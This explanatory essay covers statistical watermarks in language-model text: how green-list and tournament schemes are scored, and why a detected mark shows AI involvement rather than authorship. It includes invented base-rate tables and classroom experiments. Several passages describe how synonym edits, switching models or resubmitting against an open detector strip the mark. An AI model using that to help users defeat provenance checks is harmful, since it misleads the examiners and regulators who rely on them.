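# Whether a watermark can show that AI wrote a text, or only that AI was involved

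## What a text watermark records

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words. At many points in a sentence, several words would work equally well, and a watermarked model uses a secret value to help choose among them. Readers don't notice the pattern, because the model could have written the same words without a watermark. A detector, a program that holds the secret value, can count how often the words in the finished text agree with it. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) traces the idea to a 2011 method that Google presumably used in Google Translate to keep machine translations out of its later training data.

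Suppose that a detector finds such a mark in a student's essay. Who wrote the essay?

The claim that AI wrote a text can mean at least three things. The weakest is AI involvement, which means that a model produced or processed at least part of the text at some point, perhaps only to correct the punctuation. AI wording is a stronger claim. It means that a model chose the words in all or part of the text, whoever supplied the content. If a student gives a model four pages of her own argument and it returns smoother prose, her essay is in AI wording. AI authorship means that a model composed both the content and the wording, with no human draft behind them. Authorship in the legal sense is a separate matter. AI authorship entails AI wording, and AI wording entails AI involvement, but the reverse is not true in either case. An examiner who suspects that a student did no work at all needs to establish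 AI authorship, and whether a detected watermark can help with that depends on how the watermark gets into the text.

### Tokens, chance and the key

Language models write in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the total. After "The committee rejected the", the probabilities might be 40% for "proposal", 25% for "plan" and 10% for "idea", with the rest spread over thousands of unlikely tokens. Software outside the neural network then draws one token at random using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Because the draw is random, the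 same prompt can give a different answer on a second try.

A watermark changes the source of the random numbers used to draw each token. An ordinary system takes them from a generator whose output nobody can reproduce. A watermarking system computes them from the last few tokens of the text and a secret number called the watermark key. A hash function combines the two into a seed for a pseudorandom number generator. The resulting numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can recompute them for every position, because the preceding tokens are in the text.

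*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that is easiest to follow. At every step, the seed splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, which are the same size in the simplest case. In a "hard" version, the model can pick only green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will pick a red token about half the time, so the probability of writing T tokens without a red one is only 1 in 2 to the power T. However, a hard rule also forbids words that the text needs. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but half the time it would be on the red list.

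Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore soften the rule by adding a constant to the logit of every green token. In many of their experiments the constant is 2, which multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the green one now comes up 88% of the time. But a word with a probability of 99.9% stays above 99% even when it is on the red list. So the key mainly affects the choice of word where the model gave several words similar probabilities.

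### From matches to a score

To check a text, the detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts the matches, that is, the tokens that fall on it. It does not need the model. Let n be the number of tokens it scores and g the chance match rate, meaning the share of tokens that would match if nobody had used the key. The score is

z = (matches − gn) / √(n · g(1 − g))

The detection score, z, is the number of matches beyond what chance would produce, divided by the standard deviation of the count under chance. Whoever operates the detector sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as a detected mark. The threshold also determines the false positive rate, which is the share of texts without the watermark that the detector reports as marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put that rate at 3 in 100,000 for a threshold of 4.

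"A Watermark for Large Language Models" gives an example with only 36 tokens. The green list was a quarter of the vocabulary, so chance would give 9 green tokens. The text had 28, for a z-score above 7. The paper puts the probability of such a surplus by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion, "leaving us extremely certain that this text is machine generated".

In that experiment the certainty was justified, because a model had generated every token after the prompt. But as the paper states, the test rejects only the hypothesis that the text was produced "with no knowledge of the red list rule". Rejecting that hypothesis means concluding that a system with the key helped choose the tokens. It doesn't show how many tokens the system chose or what the user had typed in beforehand. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) explains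 that the person checking a text has the final text and the key, but not the prompt or the unedited output. Two essays with the same tokens therefore get the same score, even if one student typed in a title and the other a complete draft.

When a detector flags a student's own draft that a model has reworded, it has correctly detected a watermark, so the flag is not a false positive. Any error is in what the examiner infers from the watermark.

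Repetition can cause genuine false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", it is green every time, so an article that prints the name fifty times collects fifty matches from one random assignment. Treating those matches as independent evidence invalidates the stated false positive rate, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each such sequence only once. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets aside 231 positions in a document of 5,454 tokens for this reason.

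### From Aaronson's proposal to SynthID-Text

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which slightly changes the text. An earlier proposal avoids this by leaving the probabilities as they are and replacing only the random numbers used to choose each token. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had been working on it during a year's leave at OpenAI, described it in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*.

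In the rule that Li and colleagues give, the key and the recent tokens determine a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The system picks the token with the largest value of u to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which pushes its value towards zero, so it is seldom chosen. Averaged over the possible values of u, each token is chosen with exactly its original probability p. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of u, so a detector looks up u for each token in the text and adds up −log(1 − u). Without a watermark, the total is about equal to the number of tokens, and with one it is higher. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens gave a reasonable signal in a prototype that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built.

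OpenAI never released it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk three years later, Aaronson attributes this partly to fear that customers would leave for a competitor, and adds that Google DeepMind has since deployed something "extremely similar" in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes that system, SynthID-Text. Its seeding method comes from Aaronson and Kirchner and from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and hashes the key together with the preceding tokens, four of them in the paper's experiments. SynthID-Text then chooses each token by a new method called tournament sampling.

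The algorithm chooses each token through a knockout competition. The seed determines several functions, each of which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary. With three functions, the algorithm draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It pairs the candidates at random and keeps the one in each pair with the higher value under the first function, choosing at random if they tie. It then compares the four winners in pairs under the second function and the last two under the third. The final winner becomes the next token. Most of the experiments used 30 rounds.

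As long as each match has two competitors, every token still appears with its original probability, averaged over the seeds. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, to test whether users could tell the difference. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, both well within chance. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude models will use a version of the same method.

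The simplest SynthID-Text detection score is the average of all the zeros and ones that the text's tokens receive across the tournament's rounds. Unmarked text averages one half, and watermarked text averages more because a 1 helps a token win. Although the watermarking method is different, the score again compares the number of matches with chance, and again uses only the tokens and the key.

### Why short and factual passages carry less signal

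How far above one half the average can rise depends on entropy, which is how much real choice the model has at a given token. A single round of the tournament shows why. If the two competitors are different words, their values amount to two coin tosses, and the winner has a 1 unless both tosses came up 0. That makes three cases in four. If both competitors are the same word, there is nothing to choose between, and the chance of a 1 is one half. Two draws produce the same word with a probability equal to the sum of the squared token probabilities, written Σp². The match rate for the first round is therefore

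1/2 + 1/4 · (1 − Σp²)

This gives 72.5% with ten equally likely words, but only about 50.5%, barely distinguishable from chance, when one word has a 99% probability. Adding rounds helps only up to a point, because the surviving candidates grow more alike. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that entropy and detectability both decline with each layer of such a watermark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues derive a comparable limit for the green list using spike entropy. For one token, spike entropy is the sum of p/(1 + cp) over the vocabulary, where the constant c depends on the size of the green list and the strength of the boost. With half the vocabulary green and a boost of 2, c is about 0.76, and the expected share of green tokens is at least 0.88 times the average spike entropy. When the probability is spread thinly over many words, spike entropy is close to 1 and the guaranteed share is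 close to 88%. When one word has all the probability, spike entropy is 0.57 and the guaranteed share is 50%, the same as expected by chance.

A test of the theory used about 500 news-like passages of about 200 tokens each. Their average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the formula predicts an average of at least 142.2 green tokens per 200. The actual average was 159.5, and 98.4% of the passages scored above 4.

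In one of the misses, the model was continuing a local sports report from the middle of a quotation, and it reproduced the words of the original human-written article, apparently from memory. The text scored −1.13, slightly below chance. A watermarked model had produced every token, but reciting the article left it no choices in which to embed a watermark. Names, dates, titles, formulas and most computer code have the same effect on a smaller scale. A dry factual paragraph may therefore carry hardly any signal even if AI wrote all of it.

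Length also matters, because a short text has few open choices. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, an illustrated explainer from a media company, prints a 55-word paragraph in which eight words could easily have been different. Seven of the eight match the key in the marked version, and four do in the unmarked version. The formula gives seven matches a score of only 2.1, and about one in 28 unmarked paragraphs of this kind would score at least that high by chance. Eight matches would score 2.8, so a paragraph with so few open choices cannot reach a threshold of 4, even if a model wrote all of it. If the match rate stays the same, a text four times as long scores twice as high, because the surplus of matches grows with n and the random variation only with √n.

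### When AI chose only some of the tokens

In the cases so far, the whole text has come from one source. Li and colleagues point out that in an essay that a person and a model wrote together, each token either carries signal or is noise, and the noise behaves as it would in a purely human text. This is enough to calculate the expected score.

Take a chance match rate of one half, and assume that 70% of the tokens that AI chose match the key. Tokens that a person chose match half the time. Let f be the share of tokens that AI chose. The expected number of matches is then

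n · (0.7f + 0.5(1 − f)) = n · (0.5 + 0.2f)

Subtracting the 0.5n that chance would produce leaves a surplus of 0.2fn. The standard deviation is 0.5√n. Dividing the one by the other gives

z = 0.4 · f · √n

The detector reports a single score that combines the share of AI wording with the length of the text, so different combinations can give the same score. A passage of 160 tokens, all chosen by AI, should have 112 matches where chance would give 80, for a score of 5.06. A text of 1,000 tokens, 40% of them chosen by AI, should have 580 matches where chance would give 500, which also gives a score of 5.06.

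| Tokens in the text | Share chosen by AI | Tokens chosen by AI | Expected matches | Matches by chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 100% | 160 | 112 | 80 | 5.06 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 580 | 500 | 5.06 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 800 | 2,160 | 2,000 | 5.06 |
| 16,000 | 10% | 1,600 | 8,320 | 8,000 | 5.06 |

All four texts have the same score, comfortably above a threshold of 4. An examiner who sees only the score cannot tell a short answer written entirely by a model from a long thesis in which nine out of ten words are the student's own. Knowing the length helps only if the examiner also knows the match rate. If that rate were 60% instead of 70%, as it might be in a more factual text, an all-AI passage would need 640 tokens to reach the same score of 5.06.

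This simplified model gives the average score, around which any actual text will vary by about one point. It treats all AI-chosen tokens as equally likely to match, though entropy changes from word to word. It also assumes that a token keeps its signal even if the tokens around it change. In practice the seed depends on the preceding tokens, so changing a word can also spoil the match of the next few words, and He and colleagues count a token as carrying signal only if both the token and the context that seeded it are intact. In a test by Li and colleagues on 400-token texts, swapping 5% of the tokens for synonyms cut the detection rate from 87.8% to 64.7%. These were low-entropy texts, whose signal was weak to begin with, but if only the swapped tokens lost their signal, the simple formula would have the average score fall by just 5%.

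Not all real detectors simply count matches. SynthID-Text can weight the early rounds of the tournament more heavily than the late ones, and *TextSeal* (2026) does so when it computes a z-score for the scheme, because the early rounds carry more of the evidence. The gain may be small, since *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the weighted score performs about as well as the plain average. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a detector that learns from examples and returns a probability that the text is watermarked. Its only two categories are watermarked and unwatermarked, so it has no separate category for an essay that is half AI-written.

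The trade-off between AI share and length roughly survives these refinements. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on Blopig, an Oxford research group's blog, describes a toy simulation of a tournament watermark in which the score grew with the square root of length and fell roughly in a straight line as human tokens replaced the model's. Both results match the formula. Li and colleagues ask how small the AI share can get, as texts grow longer, before no test can detect it. They prove that adding up token scores is often not the best method, and they construct a better test that looks for unusual concentrations of high scores. But if the entropy per token stays constant, both methods require that the AI share shrink no faster than 1/√n. A better detector can pick up fainter marks, but it still gives the same result for a little AI wording in a long text as for a lot of it in a short one.

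A detection score reflects how the words were chosen, and it depends on both the share of AI wording and the length of the text. He et al. conclude that a positive result for a whole document does not show how much of it carries the watermark or where, so they and others have developed separate methods to estimate the share.

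## What AI companies say a detected mark shows

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with EU law. According to the announcement, a watermark can only show that Claude "was likely involved with the content at some point". It cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. It also has no bearing on who owns the text, who counts as its author or who is legally responsible for it.

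### Which Claude text carries the mark

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from the new Claude Fable 5.2 to the much older Opus 3. Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, so it appears in text from any product, including the chat app, the programming tool Claude Code, and the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Customers who use the supported models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services also get marked text. Someone who uses another company's writing assistant could therefore hand in text with a Claude watermark without knowing that the assistant runs on Claude.

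The law behind the mark is European, but Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

Whether a text carries the mark depends on its date as well as the model, because coverage grew in steps. The 10 November version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* did not list Opus 3, and for three other models it gave that same day as the deadline for completing the rollout on Amazon's cloud. Even now, text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the mark if a developer has changed the settings called temperature, top_p and top_k, which control how freely the software draws the next token. At a temperature of zero, for example, the software always takes the most likely token, so there is no random draw for the key to influence.

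### Who can look for it

Far fewer people can check for the mark than can produce it. In early December the text detector was still in private preview. Anthropic offers it to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected businesses that must check their own Claude output. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* provides a web tool that anyone can use, but the tool reads only the signed note that Claude attaches to files such as images, and does not check text. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) points out that most people cannot test a text for the mark.

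A university can apply for access as an educational organisation, but a student it accuses fits none of the categories, and so may be unable to repeat the test or try the detector on essays from before Claude had a watermark. The student also cannot look up how often the detector is wrong, because neither the announcement nor the help page gives a false positive rate or a detection rate.

Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on its watermark, gave the newspaper *China Science Daily* a reason for keeping detectors closed in 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. With an open detector, an attacker could submit a text, reword it and submit it again until the mark disappeared.

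### "Generated", "written" and "processed"

Anthropic's wording is looser elsewhere in the announcement. Anthropic writes that someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude", and later that the key can show how likely it is that the text "was partly written by Claude". The help page uses the phrase "generated or processed by Claude".

"Generated," "processed" and "partly written" make different claims. Engineers say a model generates every token it returns, even when it is translating a text or smoothing the sentences in a person's draft. Most other readers will take "generated by Claude" to mean that Claude composed the text, which the mark can't establish. "Processed" claims too little, because it would also cover a text that Claude read and returned unchanged, where the watermark would have almost nothing to act on. "Partly written" is closest to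 what a detected mark shows. The watermark affects only words that Claude had some freedom to choose, so unless the result is a false positive, at least part of the text is in AI wording.

A detection score measures how unlikely it is that an unmarked text would match the key so well. The probability that Claude had a part in a particular essay also depends on how many similar essays involve Claude, which an examiner can't learn from the key.

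Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive" for two reasons. The first is that Claude may have played only a secondary role, since people also use it to proofread, translate, summarise or convert existing material. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press offices that a release their own staff had drafted could carry the mark after Claude merely tidied it up. The second is that people may later edit marked text, excerpt it or combine it with other material. A historian who quotes a full page of Claude's output in a chapter about chatbots might set off the detector even if she wrote the rest of the chapter herself.

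The mark does not identify a user, an organisation or a conversation. Even if it correctly shows that Claude chose words in a student's essay, it can't show whether the student, a tutor or a hired translator used Claude. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a commentary in the Australian university publication Monash Lens, adds that the mark does not show how much Claude influenced the ideas.

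### Google and OpenAI

Google has said less about what a mark in text means. In 2024 Google DeepMind described SynthID as a way to find out whether content, "or part of it", came from Google's AI tools. This wording covers texts that came only partly from AI, but it doesn't specify what the tools did to that part.

It has been hard to establish even which Gemini text carries the mark. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small European game asked about text from the Gemini API. Someone first replied that it had no watermark and that Google was not planning one. After checking with the team, the same person corrected this and said that text from both the API and Google AI Studio carries the watermark. According to a further reply, Google does not publish the date on which each model's watermark began.

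According to the same reply, Google has no public or self-service tool for finding the mark in text from its hosted API. The SynthID Detector portal accepts only images, video and audio. Google's open-source text detector works only for people who run a model themselves with their own keys. A detection service on Google Cloud was in private preview for images, with text support in development and no release date. So a teacher who suspects that an essay came from Gemini has no ready way to check for the mark.

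OpenAI introduced a text watermark later than the other two. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said its teams were prioritizing images, audio and video. In September 2026, its customer guidance page *EU AI Act* still mentioned watermarks only for images and audio. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presented a text watermark, but called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

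The method, textGrain, changes how likely the model is to choose each word. In Li's example, "warm" and "cold" are equally likely to come next in a sentence about the weather. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its original chance, as in SynthID-Text. Unlike in some earlier methods, the choice also stays partly random after the key and the preceding words are fixed. OpenAI limits how much of this randomness the watermark may remove.

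Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that eligible text from ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex would carry OpenAI's watermark by default in the EU within weeks. Text from these products stays unmarked elsewhere, though business customers in any country can switch the watermark on for selected models in the API. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

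OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree on what that report means. According to 樊, OpenAI says the mark cannot show how much of a passage a person wrote and how much AI did, who owns the passage or is liable for it, which account it came from, or whether its contents are true. Li adds that present methods cannot distinguish a text that AI composed from one that a person wrote and AI polished, because the detector does not analyze what the words mean or which ideas matter.

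Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has published some error rates. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics.

### What a flag means among 1,000 essays

A detector can be right nearly every time about whether AI was involved in a text and still provide little evidence of whether AI composed it.

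Suppose a university collects 1,000 essays, each from a different student. Students wrote 700 of them without AI. Another 150 students wrote a draft in their own language and had a model translate it into English, 100 had a model rewrite an English draft, and 50 gave a model the assignment and had it write the essay. All 300 who used AI chose the same watermarked model and submitted its output unchanged, and the university has the matching detector. These figures and the detection rates in the table are invented.

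| How the essay came about | Essays | Share flagged | Expected flags | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 700 | 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.25% |
| Student's draft, AI translation | 150 | 95% | 142.5 | 50.8% |
| Student's draft, AI rewriting | 100 | 90% | 90 | 32.1% |
| AI alone | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 16.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 280.7 | 100% |

The detector flags about 281 essays. AI was involved in 99.75% of them but composed only about 17%, so an examiner who took every flag as proof that the student had written nothing would be wrong about five times in six.

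Evidence supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of that support. A mark is 950 times as likely in an essay that AI composed as in one that a student wrote alone (95% against 0.1%). When the alternative is that AI rewrote the student's essay, the ratio is 1.06 (95% against 90%). When the alternative is that AI translated it, the ratio is exactly 1, so the mark doesn't help an examiner decide whether AI composed the essay or translated it.

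A flag is still some evidence that AI composed an essay. It raises the chance from 5%, for an essay picked at random, to 17%. Nearly all of that increase comes from ruling out the students who worked alone. AI composed 16.7% of the 300 essays that involved AI, and 17.0% of the essays in that group that the detector flags.

A lower false positive rate would hardly raise the share of flagged essays that AI composed, because it affects only the 700 essays in the first row. If the rate fell to zero, the detector would flag 280 essays instead of 280.7, and AI would still have composed 17% of them. At OpenAI's target of 1%, ten times the rate in the example, the detector would wrongly flag seven students. The share of flagged essays that involved AI would drop to 97.6%, but the share that AI composed would drop only slightly, to 16.6%. Catching every AI-assisted essay wouldn't raise that share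 either, because the detector would also catch the remaining translations and rewritten drafts.

Information about how the students work does change the figure. If the university knows that nobody had a text translated and removes those 150 essays from the calculation, the share that AI composed doubles to 34%. In a course where 200 students had AI compose their essays, 50 had a draft translated and 50 had a draft rewritten, the share would be 67% with the same error rates. An examiner can't get this information from the mark.

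The false positive rate does matter for the weaker conclusion that AI was involved, especially where few people use AI. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 essays involved AI, with the three kinds of use in the same proportions as before. The detector would flag about nine of these ten and, at a false positive rate of 1%, about ten of the 990 that students wrote alone, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned in 2024 that even with a low rate, checking large volumes of text would produce "a large number of total false positives" (quoted by the news site SiliconANGLE, 2024).

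### When the detector finds nothing

In the original example, about 719 essays pass without a flag, and 20 of them involved AI. A student whose essay passes therefore has a 2.8% chance of having used AI, down from 30% before the test. On these figures, a missing mark would be good evidence that the student didn't use AI. But the figures hold only if every AI user chose the one model whose mark the detector can find and left its output unchanged.

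The first assumption fails because each company has its own key. T. J. Thomson, a digital media researcher at RMIT University, told the Australian magazine Information Age that each company's system "can only detect patterns created by its own software". If half the students in each AI group had used another company's model, about 160 AI-assisted essays would go unflagged, and the chance that an unflagged essay involved AI would be about 19%.

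Students also edit their essays. When OpenAI replaced a quarter of the words in 400-token texts with synonyms, its detection rate fell from 92% to 17%, according to 樊. Suppose the students who used the marked model edited their essays as heavily, and the university's detector performed no better. An essay without a flag would then have a 28% chance of AI involvement, almost the same as the 30% before the test.

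Anthropic says a mark can also be missing because the passage is too short, the text was mixed into other writing, the platform doesn't support the mark, or the model didn't yet have it when it produced the text. It therefore warns that the lack of a detected mark doesn't mean Claude had no part in a text. Even a perfect Claude detector could not show that a student wrote an essay without AI, because a different model might have produced it.

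These gaps affect some users more than others. A student who had AI compose her whole essay has a reason to hide it, unlike one who had her own draft translated in a course that allows translation. Li expects textGrain to work mainly against people who copy and paste without changing anything, and Thomson suspects that people with more technical knowledge will edit the text or switch to a model without a watermark. If 40 of the 50 students in the last row of the table did this and escaped detection, and nothing else changed, the detector would flag about 243 essays. The share of those that AI composed would fall from 17% to about 4%.

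## A person's draft corrected or rewritten by AI

A student has written a 1,000-token essay (about 750 words) arguing that her town should keep its main street closed to cars. One sentence reads, "The council have close the street in 2019, and since then the shops has lost less customers than they feared." She pastes the essay into a model that watermarks its output. Whether a detector later finds a watermark depends mostly on what she asks the model to do.

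### Four requests for one essay

If she asks the model to fix only the grammar, it returns "The council closed the street in 2019, and since then the shops have lost fewer customers than they feared." Everything in that sentence is hers except "closed", "have" and "fewer", where the model had little choice because English grammar allows hardly anything else.

If the writer asks for a better style, she might get "The council closed the street in 2019, and shops have since lost fewer customers than their owners had feared." The model made some real choices here, such as writing "owners" instead of "traders", but they are scattered among words that it copied.

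If the writer asks the model to restructure and rewrite her essay, it might produce "Shopkeepers expected to lose many customers when the council closed the street in 2019, but the damage has been smaller than they feared." The model chose most of the words in this sentence, as well as how to begin it and how to join its parts. If the model only restructures the essay by moving her paragraphs around, it copies her words and chooses new ones only where the paragraphs meet.

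When AI summarizes a draft, nearly every sentence is new, but the summary is short and keeps the draft's names, dates and key terms. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) groups summaries with translations and code as text whose wording the task restricts, which makes a watermark harder to embed.

The table applies the formula for mixed texts from the first section to all four requests. The shares of AI-chosen tokens are invented. The last column assumes a weaker watermark, in which 60% of AI-chosen tokens match the key instead of 70%.

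| Request | Tokens returned | Share chosen by AI | Score at 70% match rate | Score at 60% match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the grammar | 1,000 | 3% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Polish the style | 1,000 | 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Restructure and rewrite | 1,000 | 90% | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Summarise | 150 | 80% | 3.9 | 2.0 |

Only the rewritten essay exceeds a threshold of 4 in both columns. Its watermark supports the claim that AI chose much of the essay's wording, but not that AI was the author, because the student wrote the draft.

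The corrected essay would pass the threshold only about once in 7,000 times, even at the higher match rate. A flag would therefore be evidence that the model did more than fix the grammar. On a text of this length, a watermark can help distinguish a light correction from a heavy rewrite, but it can't distinguish a heavy rewrite from an essay that AI composed.

The polished essay is harder to judge. At a match rate of 70%, it would exceed a threshold of 4 about 7% of the time, but it would exceed the lower threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate more than half the time. Whether the essay is flagged therefore depends as much on the operator's choice of threshold as on what the student did. A detected watermark would show that AI chose some of the wording, but not whether it chose a fifth of it or nearly all.

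The summary scores far lower than the rewrite, although it keeps hardly any of the student's sentences. If the detector flags the summary, the watermark is evidence that AI worded it, but the points are still the student's.

### Why copied words dilute the score

A chatbot that returns a corrected essay usually writes the whole text out again, one token at a time, with the draft in its prompt. If the draft says "The council closed the street in 2019", the model is almost certain to write "2019" after "in". Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the general problem of predictable text with the sentence that begins "The quick brown fox", which a person and a model will finish in the same way. When a model copies a draft, almost every word is this predictable, even if the writer chose it freely.

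If the model makes about one error per 1,000 tokens when copying, it must give each correct token a probability of about 99.9%. In the first round of SynthID-Text's tournament, the copied words would then match the key only 50.05% of the time, practically the same rate as if the student had typed them herself.

The detector can't separate the words the model copied from the words it chose, so it scores the whole text. In the corrected essay, the 30 tokens that AI chose should produce 21 matches, six more than the 15 expected by chance. Those 30 tokens alone would score 2.2, but the other 970 add random variation and almost no surplus matches, which lowers the score to 0.4.

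One possible remedy is to give predictable tokens less weight, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*. This suits computer code, where often only one token fits and a language model can predict it from the code alone. But a word copied from a draft may be predictable only to someone who has the draft. Without the draft, "feared" in the student's sentence looks like a free choice, because "expected" would also have fitted.

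*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* describes the same difficulty. In its experiments, models reworded existing texts to add a watermark, and the detector had to estimate entropy without the originals. Ignoring tokens that seemed predictable brought only modest gains of at most 20%.

The strength of the watermark's signal also depends on how a person uses the corrections. The Monash Lens commentary describes a hypothetical philosopher who asks Claude for copy-editing advice and adopts the suggestions that make the argument clearer. If Claude lists its suggestions and the philosopher types single words from the list into the manuscript, those words lose the little signal they had, because the seed for each word came from the tokens before it in Claude's list, and different tokens come before it in the manuscript. If the seed depends on the preceding four tokens,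 a whole sentence pasted from the list would keep its signal from the fifth token on.

### Why light editing can register in a long document

At a match rate of 70%, a text of n tokens reaches an average score of 4 if the AI chose a fraction 10/√n of them. That fraction is 50% for a 400-token text, 32% for the student's essay and 7% for a 20,000-token thesis.

If a model polishes such a thesis and chooses 10% of its tokens, the average score is 5.7. The detector would probably flag the thesis, even though the author chose most of the words.

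Whether the author submitted the thesis to the model all at once or a chapter at a time makes no difference, because the company's key is the same. But an examiner who checks each chapter separately might find no watermark in any of them, even if the thesis as a whole shows a clear one, because ten chapters of 2,000 tokens would score only about 1.8 each on average.

If AI changed only 3% of the tokens in a document of about 111,000 tokens (roughly 83,000 words, a plausible length for a doctoral thesis), the document would still have an average watermark score of 4. This assumes that the corrections carry as much signal as freely chosen words. Pure grammar corrections carry less, so the text would have to be longer to reach the same score.

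A weaker watermark also lowers the score. At a match rate of 60%, the polished 20,000-token thesis scores 2.8, which passes a threshold set at a 1% false positive rate but not a threshold of 4. Some systems may be weaker still. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran Google's public SynthID-Text code on two freely downloadable models and scored the output with the plain average. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 56% to 59% of 400-token passages that the models had written entirely. The formula would give about the same detection rate for a match rate of 56%, and the thesis would then score only 1.8.

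A watermark flag on a short essay is evidence against a student's claim that a model only lightly polished her work, but a flag on a long thesis may not be.

### Experiments on human essays

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark in the Classroom*, tested how the depth of an edit affects the watermark. They used 8,884 English essays by non-native speakers and 385 by native speakers, most between 250 and 400 words long. Two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited the essays while applying either Aaronson's watermark or the green list. They edited each essay in seven separate ways, from correcting only spelling and grammar to expanding the essay into a complete answer.

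In one comparison, Phi-4-mini corrected 200 essays by non-native speakers after being told not to change their wording or style. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of unwatermarked texts, the detector flagged 4% of the untouched essays and 25.5% of the corrected ones.

A stricter test would flag fewer than a quarter of proofread essays, because that figure comes from a threshold equivalent to a score of only about 1.6. If every corrected essay had the same expected score, that score would be about 1, and only one essay in 800 would exceed a threshold of 4. Some essays need more correction than others, so the actual share might be higher.

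Still, the result is more than light proofreading should produce. For an essay of about 320 words to have an average score of 1, AI must have chosen around 12% of the tokens, assuming a match rate of 70%. Perhaps the essays contained many errors, or the model changed more than it was told to. A flag may therefore show that a model did more than correct the grammar, even when the student asked only for that.

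Xie and colleagues also compared essays with others that had received the kind of editing a teacher allows, rather than with unmarked text. The table gives their results for Aaronson's watermark when the teacher allows only grammar correction and sets the threshold from 30 grammar-corrected essays by non-native speakers.

| Edit | Flagged, Phi-4-mini | Flagged, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling and grammar only (allowed) | 3.4% | 2.3% |
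| Also fix awkward sentences | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| Reorder or rephrase within paragraphs | 52.5% | 56.0% |
| Improve the logical flow | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Improve readability and clarity | 70.1% | 66.4% |
| Improve transitions and flow | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Expand the essay | 99.9% | 91.0% |

Except in the first row, the figures cover only essays that the model changed substantially, so the rates for all essays with those edits would presumably be lower. The detector distinguishes grammar correction from expansion very well, but is less good at distinguishing it from intermediate edits.

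The detector loses much of that ability when the teacher allows heavier editing. If students may use a model to improve their transitions, the detector flags only 67.8% of the expanded essays from Phi-4-mini and 12.3% of those from Qwen. Yet many teachers would care most about the difference between improving transitions and adding new material.

The student's command of English also affects the result. Given the same instruction, the models changed non-native speakers' essays more and left a stronger mark on them. With a threshold based almost entirely on native speakers' essays, the detector flagged 12.7% of the non-native speakers who had used only the permitted grammar correction, although the target was 5%. Those essays did contain more AI wording, but the students had followed the rule.

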